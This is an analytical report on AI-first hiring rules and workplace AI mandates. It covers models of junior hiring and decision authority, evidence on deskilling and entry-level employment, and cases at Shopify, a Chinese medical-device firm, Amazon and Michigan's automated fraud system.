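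Junior hiring can swing sharply on the way to the new balance. After a large jump in productivity, the seniors already in place can do most of the work, so companies stop hiring juniors. Some years later, too few people have become seniors, so companies hire juniors in large numbers, which can lead to another surplus. Friebel and colleagues call the people who start their careers during the freeze a "lost cohort" because they have fewer chances to work and learn.

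In the basic version of the model, a company that trains nobody is no worse off than the others, because it can hire seniors at the market wage. All companies share the resulting shortage of seniors, so each has little reason to prevent it. Friebel and colleagues then add knowledge that is useful only inside one company, such as knowing which supplier bills freight separately. With this addition, a company that stops hiring juniors loses value itself, because the seniors it hires from outside are less productive than the ones it would have promoted.

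The model relies on companies hiring again once senior staff become scarce. An AI-first hiring rule could delay that, because managers must show that AI cannot do the work before they hire. A manager who wants five trainees now so that the department has senior staff in 2032 cannot easily show that AI is unable to process this year's invoices.

### Giving people a reason to keep learning

A company that keeps reviewers on the payroll also needs them to keep looking into the cases. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted Aghion and Tirole's model of authority to ask when a company should let a person decide so that she keeps putting effort into gathering information.

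In their version, an AI system does the superior's research at no extra cost, and either the AI system or the person can make the final decision. *E*, *e* and α mean the same as before, and the company's favourite option is worth 1 to the company. The new number, β, is what the company's favourite option is worth to the person if her own favourite is worth 1. A clerk might prefer to pay the suppliers who telephone her most often.

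When the AI system decides, her knowledge matters only if it has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. When she decides, her knowledge always matters, and she gains 1 − β*E* on average by having it. If the cost of her effort is *e*²/2, she chooses

*e* = 1 − *E* when the AI system decides, and *e* = 1 − β*E* when she decides.

She therefore tries harder when the decision is hers, unless β is 1 and she likes the AI system's choice as much as her own. The company's average result is *e*α + (1 − *e*)*E* if she decides and *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α if the AI system does. The table shows the results for an α of 0.9 and a β of 0.5.

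| How often AI finds the best option | How often she finds the facts if she decides | How often she finds them if AI decides | Company's result if she decides | Company's result if AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 90% | 80% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 53% | 5% | 0.92 | 0.95 |

This company is worse off with an AI system that succeeds half the time than with no AI system, because the clerk relies on it and finds out less herself. The company would prefer one that succeeds 20% of the time. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic AI", which a company biases towards choices the person dislikes so that she works harder to avoid them.

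With these numbers, the company should stop giving her authority once the AI system succeeds about 88% of the time. From about 89%, the company also does better letting the AI decide than having no AI system. It should hand over authority at a lower success rate if her aims are further from its own, and whenever *E* is at least as large as α, it should do so however hard she would work. Whether the company prefers weaker AI also depends on how much her effort falls as AI improves. If her effort hardly falls, the company gains from every improvement.

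Athey and colleagues model the effort the clerk puts into understanding one decision, but not her salary or the skill she builds up over the years. Including skill would strengthen the case for leaving some decisions with her, since looking into a bank-account change today should make her better at judging the next one, though including her salary would weaken that case. A company could reasonably let the agent decide routine matches, where it is almost always right, and leave new bank accounts to the clerks even when the agent is slightly better at judging them.

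### Whether using AI weakens skill

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. They compared only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

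A fall of 6 percentage points is large for such a short time, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10. The fall is consistent with doctors losing skill, but the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of it.

Experiments on learning give better evidence of cause. In a trial that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published for Anthropic in early 2026, 52 programmers, most of them junior, had to use a software library they did not know. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group finished the programming task about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the part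 of the quiz closest to a reviewer's job.

Within the assisted group, people who asked the AI system for explanations did better than those who only had it write the code. But people chose how to use it, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked for more explanations.

Friebel and colleagues cite a randomized experiment with a similar result. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students in Turkey an AI chatbot for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice but 17% worse than the control group in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

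The two experiments show that AI can reduce what beginners learn in one or a few sessions. They do not show how years of reviewing an agent's work affect a clerk, and no participant was learning to process invoices. They suggest that a department should be careful about how its trainees use the agent, because a trainee who only approves its answers may never learn to find the wrong ones.

### Whether companies are hiring fewer beginners

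The best-known evidence comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, which handles pay for about one in six American workers, to compare jobs that AI could affect a great deal with jobs it could affect less. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, they report that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed jobs fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In less exposed jobs, employment of the same age group grew by about 10%. Young workers in exposed jobs were therefore

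1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

below where they would have been if they had kept pace. The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. Roughly half of it comes from growth in other jobs, so it does not mean that one in five of the exposed jobs has disappeared.

The gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employment fell among young workers in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose among experienced workers in jobs that depend more on knowledge gained through practice. These figures show little sign of a codifier's curse so far. But the experienced workers now in demand got their practice in junior jobs years ago, so the figures are also consistent with a shortage later.

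Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them. The gap remains when they leave out technology companies or allow for interest rates and remote work. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI came into wide use. The gap is also larger in their sample than in national surveys.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data and compared it with earlier downturns. They measured how much young people's employment fell in exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtracted the same measure for people aged 35 to 44. In administrative records up to the end of 2025, the relative fall was about 16%. Long before ChatGPT, it was about 15% around the 2001 recession and about 18%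 around the 2008 recession.

Employment of young workers in exposed industries apparently falls whenever companies cut back, with or without AI. In the earlier downturns, employment of older people in those industries fell too, whereas this time it held up or grew slightly. The result also depends on the method used. In a separate household survey, the relative fall was 12% by one calculation and 2% by another, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. Meng and Chen conclude that the data are consistent with young people finding it harder to get into these jobs, but they cannot attribute this to AI.

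*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, looked at people who were never hired. It found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its pace from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the shortfall consists of jobs that the earlier trend would have added. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. The report warns that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

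The change seems to affect new graduates as soon as they leave university. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. A graduate who takes a job in a shop when they would otherwise have joined accounts payable does not learn to judge invoices.

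Studies that follow individual companies come closer to the decision that a hiring rule affects, but their findings conflict. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) summarizes research by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum in which companies that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22% from 2023. Meng and Chen cite a Danish study that found no decline in early-career employment specific to adopters, and another study that linked a coding assistant to more hiring of junior programmers. The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and hiring leaders. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said they increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they reduced it. Because the survey counts employers rather than jobs, deep cuts at a few large companies could outweigh many small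 increases.

All these comparisons are difficult because companies choose whether to adopt AI. A company that expects weak sales, for example, may both buy AI and stop hiring as a result. McKinsey Quarterly mentions another possible cause of unemployment among young graduates, remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that it accounts for much of the rise. None of these studies isolates companies with an AI-first hiring rule. To measure the rule's effect, researchers would need to compare these companies with similar ones that use the same AI without the rule, and track who joins, leaves and gets promoted.

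### Practising on simulated cases

A company can protect its supply of reviewers without waiting for that research. Catalini and colleagues mainly recommend simulated practice, which suits accounts payable well because the department has years of old invoices and knows how most turned out.

Simulation can give people a lot of experience in a short time. A clerk who checks 160 invoices in a day sees only about three errors. If she spends a tenth of her day, or 48 minutes, on practice cases that take three minutes each, she can do 16. If half of them contain a planted error, she sees eight errors, and she learns the right answer immediately. Even if a simulated error teaches her only half as much as a real one, she learns more in those 48 minutes than in the rest of the day.

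The simulated cases will mostly resemble known frauds, however, and nothing happens to a clerk who gets one wrong. Simulation also can't teach her to tell from a supplier's voice on the phone that something is wrong. It also adds a cost, because trainees used to process real invoices while they learned. Most importantly, simulations only maintain the skills of people the company already employs. The department of 20 would still have only seven well-practised reviewers after ten years.

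### Returning to manual work

The department could instead have its clerks process some invoices without the agent. Doing 50 of the 1,000 daily invoices by hand, at six minutes each, takes five hours and costs $200 at $40 an hour. If the agent processes the same 50 separately, the company can compare the answers and learn something about how well the clerks and the agent each do the work.

Doctors in the Polish study still examined many patients without AI after it was introduced, and their results in those examinations got worse. Occasional unassisted work may therefore be too little, or people may need feedback on what they missed. The study did not test different amounts of unassisted work, so it doesn't show how much would be enough.

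Rotation is most useful for the cases that the company would most want a person to handle in an emergency. An experienced clerk would learn nothing from 49 of 50 randomly chosen invoices. Ten bank account changes and a few disputed deliveries would be better practice, though a trainee needs to see ordinary invoices too.

### Keeping some junior posts

Only hiring replaces the people who leave. A company could exempt a fixed number of trainee posts from its AI-first rule and judge those posts by how many competent reviewers they produce. It does not need to keep the department at its old size. If it expects to need ten reviewers in the long run and 10% leave each year, one successful trainee a year is enough.

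Some large employers plan to resume or increase hiring of beginners. Kellogg Insight, published by Northwestern University's business school, reports that IBM announced a substantial increase in entry-level hiring, that Reddit's chief executive promised to "go heavy" on new graduates, and that PwC recommitted to such hiring in about a fifth of its office locations after partly cutting it back. These are mostly announcements. Reddit's reason was that graduates are "AI native", but hiring people who are good at using agents does not guarantee that anyone will teach them to judge the work.

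Total headcount is a poor measure of whether a company is keeping its promise, because a company that hires mostly senior people can grow for years while training hardly anyone. Fortune (2026) describes PwC data in which companies that use AI heavily added staff faster than the least exposed ones, with signs that hiring had shifted towards senior people.

The main difficulty is that a trained clerk can leave for a rival that trained nobody. A company can reduce this risk by paying her more once she is qualified. The risk is also smaller when she learns things specific to the company, such as how its suppliers work, because that knowledge is worth less to other employers. For general skills, employers might share the cost of training through an industry scheme, or a government might subsidize it.

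### If nobody will need the skill

People stopped learning to do long calculations by hand once calculators were reliable, and few employers regret it. If agents become nearly perfect at accounts payable, a company that spent ten years training reviewers will have wasted the money. The model of Athey and colleagues supports this argument, since in it the decision goes to AI once AI is good enough.

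A company has to decide before it knows how good agents will become. Suppose a scheme to train reviewers costs $200,000 a year, net of the value of trainees' work, or $2 million over ten years. If the company drops the scheme and turns out to need reviewers, it loses $8 million through fraud, late payments and hurried recruitment. Ignoring interest, the scheme is worthwhile if the chance of needing reviewers is above 25%. That threshold rises if the company can hire experienced reviewers elsewhere, and falls if its competitors have stopped training them too.

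Some skills are also more likely than others to be needed again. Clerks can probably forget how to enter an invoice by hand without causing problems. They are more likely to need the ability to question a new bank account, because fraudsters will keep changing their methods to get past the agent. Somebody also has to establish that the agent has become reliable enough to work without reviewers, and this will be harder after most of the company's reviewers have left.

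## What happened at organizations that mandated AI or automation

Several organizations, including an online-shopping company, a maker of medical devices and a state government, have followed a rule favouring AI or automation long enough for outsiders to see some of the results. A company that stops training reviewers may not find out for years whether it made a mistake, but other problems with AI appear sooner.

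### Shopify after the memo

Shopify had about 7,600 employees at the end of 2025, nine months after Lütke's memo, down from 8,100 a year earlier. Over the same year, revenue rose from $8.88 billion to nearly $11.56 billion, according to *Shopify revenues rise as company continues AI push* (Sagan, 2026). Revenue per employee rose from about $1.1 million to $1.5 million. Operating income also grew, from $1.07 billion to $1.46 billion, according to *Shopify posts 30% revenue growth and launches $2bn buyback* (Vimal, 2026).

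These are the results a defender of the rule would hope for. Headcount also fell by 6%, when Shopify had expected it to stay roughly flat, so the rule may have had some effect. But Sagan attributes part of the fall to ordinary departures and notes that Shopify has laid off staff in small batches for years. Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work the staff did. Shopify earns fees on its merchants' sales, which grew by 29% in 2025, but a merchant that doubles its sales doesn't need twice as much work from Shopify's programmers.

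Isolating the effect of Shopify's rule would require the company to publish how many hires managers requested, how many it refused, and what happened to the work afterwards.

In September 2026 Lütke said that AI was helping employees produce more, but that some of the output was so poor that colleagues spent extra time fixing it. He called such work "slop grenades", according to Osmonbekov's *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Shopify Went All-In on AI* (2026) describes his concern as one about measurement, because unchecked AI work can raise one employee's output while somebody else does the checking. If a clerk uses AI to write 20 reports a day instead of 10, and each takes a colleague 15 minutes to correct, the extra reports add two and a half hours to the colleague's day, while the clerk's measured output doubles.

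Lütke has also said that the question about AI use in staff reviews never counted towards anyone's assessment (Dobler, 2026, *Tobi Lütke*). The memo did not include this reassurance, so employees reading it in 2025 had good reason to think the question would count.

### A quota of 200 questions a month

Shopify asked employees to use AI but let them decide how much, whereas a large Chinese medical-device company set a specific amount. The Chinese company's experience is much better documented than Shopify's because researchers could read every question its employees typed. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the company under the pseudonym MedTech Corp.

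In March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff an AI assistant that could search its technical documents and customer records. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. But only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month. From 31 March the company required everyone to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Employees got a warning the first time they missed this target and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it repeatedly.

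The quota got people to try the assistant, and 59% had used it at least once by the end of June. But many were clearly just trying to meet the quota. Among those who used it in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last few working days of each month. Gong and colleagues classified 31% of the queries as worthless because the employee had already asked the same thing that month or the question had nothing to do with work.

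After three months, branches told headquarters that 200 queries took too much time, and headquarters halved the target without looking at what people had been asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and local managers interpreted it differently. Nineteen branches adopted the lower target immediately, others followed later, and 15 were still enforcing the old quota in December.

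Branches switched at different times, so the researchers had something close to an experiment. They could compare employees whose branch had switched with employees elsewhere who still faced the higher quota in the same month.

| Effect of halving the quota | Change per employee per month |
|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 (could be chance) |
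| Sales, among sales staff | about +7% |

About 90% of the lost queries were unnecessary. A manager who tracked only the number of queries would have seen AI use fall by 30% and might have concluded that the company was slipping back, even though its salespeople were selling more.

The sales figure is less certain than the others. It covers just over 500 people in eight branches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 13%. The estimate remained statistically significant under a method designed for small numbers of branches. Gong and colleagues can't tell whether salespeople gained because they wasted less time, asked better questions or had fewer queries to rush through at the end of the month. Headquarters did not randomize when branches switched, though those that switched early were much like the rest and had followed similar trends beforehand.

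The study compares a high quota with a lower one, so it cannot show whether a quota of 100 queries was better than no quota. The company also did not require managers to prove anything before hiring. The study does show that an organization can correct a bad rule while much of its staff still works under it. Headquarters changed the rule in July, but five months later about a third of the branches still followed the old one.

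### Paying for tokens

Other companies count the tokens their employees use. Tokens are the small chunks of text that AI systems read and write, and suppliers bill by them. A November 2026 Washington Post article, excerpted at length in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), describes employers that require a set number of tokens or hours. Arvind Karunakaran, who studies management at Stanford, told the Post that people can use a lot of tokens "without creating a lot of value". His research suggests that mandates may raise productivity at first, but employees later feel devalued and start going through the motions. He recommends letting people experiment and share what worked.

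Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), a Chinese report on AI use in performance reviews, describes some odd consequences. One internet company in Shenzhen wanted AI to generate more than 80% of its programmers' code, and programmers complained that the tracking software had counted AI-written code as human-written. At other firms, employees passed off their own plans as AI output because managers would not approve them otherwise. One worker admitted to leaving the AI's mistakes uncorrected for fear of being dismissed once it had learned the job. This is one way to resist what Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse, but it leaves the company with worse work. These are anecdotes, several from people identified by pseudonyms, and Huxiu does not say how common such behaviour is.

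Employees may have reason to hide AI use as well as to exaggerate it. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI and 24% of those who had. An employee who faces both an AI-use quota and a distrustful supervisor does best by using tokens on trivial questions and not disclosing that AI wrote her report. Her company would then have a poor record of where its errors came from.

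Rising costs seem to have done more than these complaints to change companies' minds. Bellamy's *Adobe, Amazon, and Atlassian are telling workers* (2026) reports that by July 2026 all three companies were limiting employees' AI use to save money, and that one firm's costs had reached $15 million a month. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) also links the change in incentives to rising costs. But spending doesn't measure how useful the AI use was. A manager who cuts everybody's allowance by a third saves the same amount whether people give up trivial questions or useful ones.

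### Policies made by people who seldom use AI

The executives who set these policies often have little experience using AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* between November 2025 and January 2026. More than two-thirds used AI in a typical week, but average use was only about an hour and a half a week. Indig and Johnson's newsletter *Managing the AI mandate upward* (2026) cites the same research as finding that 28% never use AI.

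An hour and a half is enough to learn that AI writes a good first draft, but probably not to learn how an automated process behaves months later, for example when a supplier changes the layout of its invoices. Indig and Johnson, who write for marketing teams, argue that daily users learn how long automation takes to build and how much checking it needs, while occasional users mainly learn that it is fast. They also cite a survey of 500 people in which senior leaders were about twice as likely as junior staff to say they had acted on AI advice that they later suspected was wrong.

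Light use by executives does not prove that their policies are bad. A chief executive can decide whether her company should adopt a tool without using it herself, provided she listens to people who do. Even Lütke, a keen user by his own account, ended up complaining about slop. Yotzov and colleagues did not ask which of the executives they surveyed had issued mandates, so nobody can use the survey to compare the mandates of heavy and light users.

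### Amazon's outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week. One kept customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for six hours. Amazon had been pressing its engineers to use AI tools and had cut about 30,000 office jobs in the previous five months, so many people assumed that one or both had caused the failures.

Amazon and press reports disagree about what happened next. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarizes Financial Times reporting that an internal briefing named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting that was to discuss it. The Decoder relays the newspaper's claim that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements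 false and repeated its denial to Fortune (2026). CNBC, which also obtained internal documents, reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, had written that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. That phrase could refer to many measures less strict than senior approval.

Amazon accepts that AI played a part in one incident, in which an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had wrongly inferred from an outdated internal guide. But it describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", blaming a user error and systems that let the error spread too far. It also stresses that no incident involved code written by AI. If Amazon counted bad AI advice as well as faulty AI-written code, it would have one AI failure for that week instead of none.

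The incident also suggests that putting a person between the AI and the system is not enough. The engineer in that position could have refused the AI's advice but apparently had no reason to doubt it, much as a clerk would have no reason to doubt an agent that quoted last year's payment policy.

After an earlier disruption to a cost-tracking service run by AWS, its cloud business, Amazon told the Financial Times that it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counted as a peer. A senior employee had told the Financial Times that engineers let an AI agent fix a problem without intervening. Amazon denied that the agent caused the outage.

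### Permission to report that AI did not help

In October 2026, seven months after the shopping site failed, Amazon published a new guideline for its software engineers that emphasizes results for customers over how much AI they use, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026). The accompanying memo, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls token counts and adoption rates "deeply flawed" and warns that engineers who chase them will raise costs. The memo does not advise anyone to stop using AI, and it predicts that AI will be central to software engineering whatever else changes.

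When engineers find that AI does not help with their work, the memo calls this "a finding, not a failing" and asks them to write down why, tell their colleagues and take it to their manager. But the memo also advises managers to watch the lowest tenth of AI users for teams that are holding back. Neely (2026) argues in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that an engineer who honestly reports that AI did not help may well be in that tenth.

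Terkowitz defends keeping the flawed numbers because, for now, they correlate with better results. That may be true at Amazon, but MedTech Corp's query counts and sales moved in opposite directions when the quota fell. A company therefore cannot assume that the correlation will hold once people know their usage is being counted.

A written record of negative findings would also help a company with an AI-first hiring rule answer Forrester's objection that no manager can prove a negative. If five departments had already recorded why agents failed at settling disputes with suppliers, the head of accounts payable could cite those findings instead of starting again. The company could retest them whenever a better agent appeared.

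### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency provides a longer record of what can happen when an organization makes automation the default and takes people out of the decision. In October 2013 it began using a system called MiDAS to detect dishonest benefit claims. MiDAS was a rule-based system, not an AI agent. It compared claims with employers' records and could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

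Some of the system's rules were crude. When an employer reported only a worker's total earnings for a 13-week quarter, the system could spread that sum evenly across the weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, lost her job, and then claimed benefits, this averaging would show her earning $500 a week for the whole quarter, as if she had been working while she claimed.

When the system found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. Many people never saw it, because it went to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. The system treated silence as grounds for finding fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, which it could collect from wages and tax refunds. On a disputed $2,000, the repayment and penalty alone could come to $10,000.

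The agency stopped issuing fully automatic findings in August 2015, after claimants challenged the practice in federal court. The state later reviewed the fraud findings from those 22 months.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 wrong findings. (The 93% error rate often cited for this case comes from an earlier, smaller batch.) Both percentages are shares of the people the agency accused of fraud, not of everyone who claimed benefits.

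Findings that involved a person were wrong about half as often as fully automated ones, but still far too often. The agency did not assign cases to people at random, so we can't tell from this comparison how much human involvement reduced errors. If an employee saw only the flagged discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire, she had little more information than the computer used.

Refunding and compensating people took much longer than switching off the automatic findings. The review finished in 2017, and the state refunded about $21 million. Claimants who wanted compensation for the harm the accusations caused had to establish that they could sue the state, which the Michigan Supreme Court confirmed in July 2022. That October, nine years after MiDAS began, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case. By then, some of the people it had wrongly accused had gone through bankruptcy.

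The agency had little reason to notice the errors sooner, because a rising number of fraud findings looked like success and the penalties brought in money. The people who knew the findings were wrong were outside the agency. Many of them were unemployed, and some learned of the accusation only when money was taken from their pay.

### What made the errors visible

The number an organization tracked did not always reveal its mistake. MedTech Corp's quota looked successful when measured by the number of queries, as did Michigan's automation when measured by the number of frauds. The mistakes came to light only when someone complained, sued or looked at a bill.

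| Case | Who bore the cost | What exposed the problem | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Benefit claimants | Appeals and lawsuits | Automatic findings ended after 22 months, compensation took nine years |
| MedTech Corp | Employees | Complaints from branches | Headquarters halved the quota after three months, 15 branches had not followed by December |
| Shopify | Colleagues who fixed poor work | Too much correction work | Lütke criticized the practice publicly after about 17 months |
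| Heavy token use | The companies themselves | Bills from AI suppliers | Some companies limited use by mid-2026 |
| Amazon's shopping site | Customers and Amazon | Customers could not buy anything | Amazon reviewed the failures within days and updated its guidance |

In these five cases, organizations reacted fastest when they lost money or when the people harmed could reach someone able to change the rule. That fits the earlier argument that a company may skip a worthwhile check if outsiders bear the losses. But five cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

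The same difference can arise within accounts payable. If the agent pays suppliers too little, they will complain. If it pays them twice, some will keep quiet, and the department could overpay for years while complaints fall and its figures improve. The head of accounts payable would have to look for those errors, for example by requesting suppliers' statements and checking them against the company's records.

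These organizations could still change course, which is some evidence that dependence on automation does not quickly become permanent. Michigan put people back into fraud decisions. But MedTech Corp kept a quota and Amazon kept AI at the centre of its engineering, so both companies corrected how people used AI but did not test whether they could manage without it. It is also too early to see the slowest kind of damage, as Shopify's memo, for example, is only about 20 months old.

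### The cases that nobody reports

Journalists write about failures and reversals, so news coverage is a poor guide to how often such rules fail. A rule that works causes no outage to report, and a company may not notice when its rule is failing slowly.

Suppose 100 companies adopt an AI-first hiring rule and 10 fail publicly. Of the other 90, 60 might do well and 30 do badly without anybody noticing, or 85 might do well and 5 do badly unnoticed. If newspapers cover all 10 public failures and 5 companies that advertise their success, readers see the same 15 stories in both cases, two-thirds of them about failures. But the failure rate is 40% in the first case and 15% in the second.

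Companies also announce successes before they have had time to achieve them. Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, cut about 4,000 jobs in February 2026, nearly half its workforce, and Dorsey attributed the decision to productivity gains from AI. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he needed fewer people after cutting 4,000 customer-support jobs. Roytburg cites both as examples of what executives now believe. An announcement made on the day of the cuts shows what a company expects, before its customers have seen the effects.

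Even the MedTech Corp study has this problem. It covered every branch, including those where nothing went wrong, but only at one company, and a company may be more willing to open its records after fixing a mistake than before.

To avoid some of these difficulties in its own evaluation, a company could copy what MedTech Corp did by accident and introduce the hiring rule in half of its departments, chosen at random, a year before the rest. If it decided beforehand what would count as failure, it would learn more from comparing error rates, staff departures and overtime in the two groups than from press reports.

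### How large the effects are so far

Surveys and payroll-style data also cover companies that don't make the news, and they show much smaller changes than the headlines suggest. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their company over the previous three years, and 89% saw no effect on productivity. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the paper's publisher, NBER, reports an average productivity gain of 0.29% across all the companies.

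Executives can misjudge their own companies, particularly if they rarely use the technology. The answers also predate the much stronger agents of 2026. A company that found little use for AI in January may be running whole processes with agents by December.

Customer service is a better place to look for large effects, because chatbots could take over some of its work early. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts global call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the most recent fall was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs, but after ChatGPT appeared they stalled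 or declined while the other jobs kept growing.

The timing is consistent with AI causing the fall but doesn't prove it. The fall is also modest, at roughly 2% a year, and the industry's managers hope for much more. The chief executive of TaskUs, a large outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

Some places have seen no decline. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, was still expanding. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* quotes the economist Torsten Slok as saying that AI "is fueling its expansion". These reports do not necessarily contradict Revelio Labs, because the Philippine figure includes information technology and other office services as well as call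 centres, and work can move to cheaper countries while the worldwide total shrinks.

People who leave call centres in middle-income countries seldom move up. Among those who change jobs, 10.8% reach technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. A company that replaces its call centre with an AI agent will not see its former workers' later jobs or pay in its accounts.

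Executives expect larger effects soon. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that over three years AI would reduce employment at their companies by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4%. American executives predicted a 1.2% fall in employment, while American employees predicted a 0.5% rise. About two-thirds of the expected reduction would come from hiring fewer people. In a company of 1,000, a 0.7% reduction means seven fewer jobs. The company would never fill four or five of those, so the people who would have held them are not in a position to complain.
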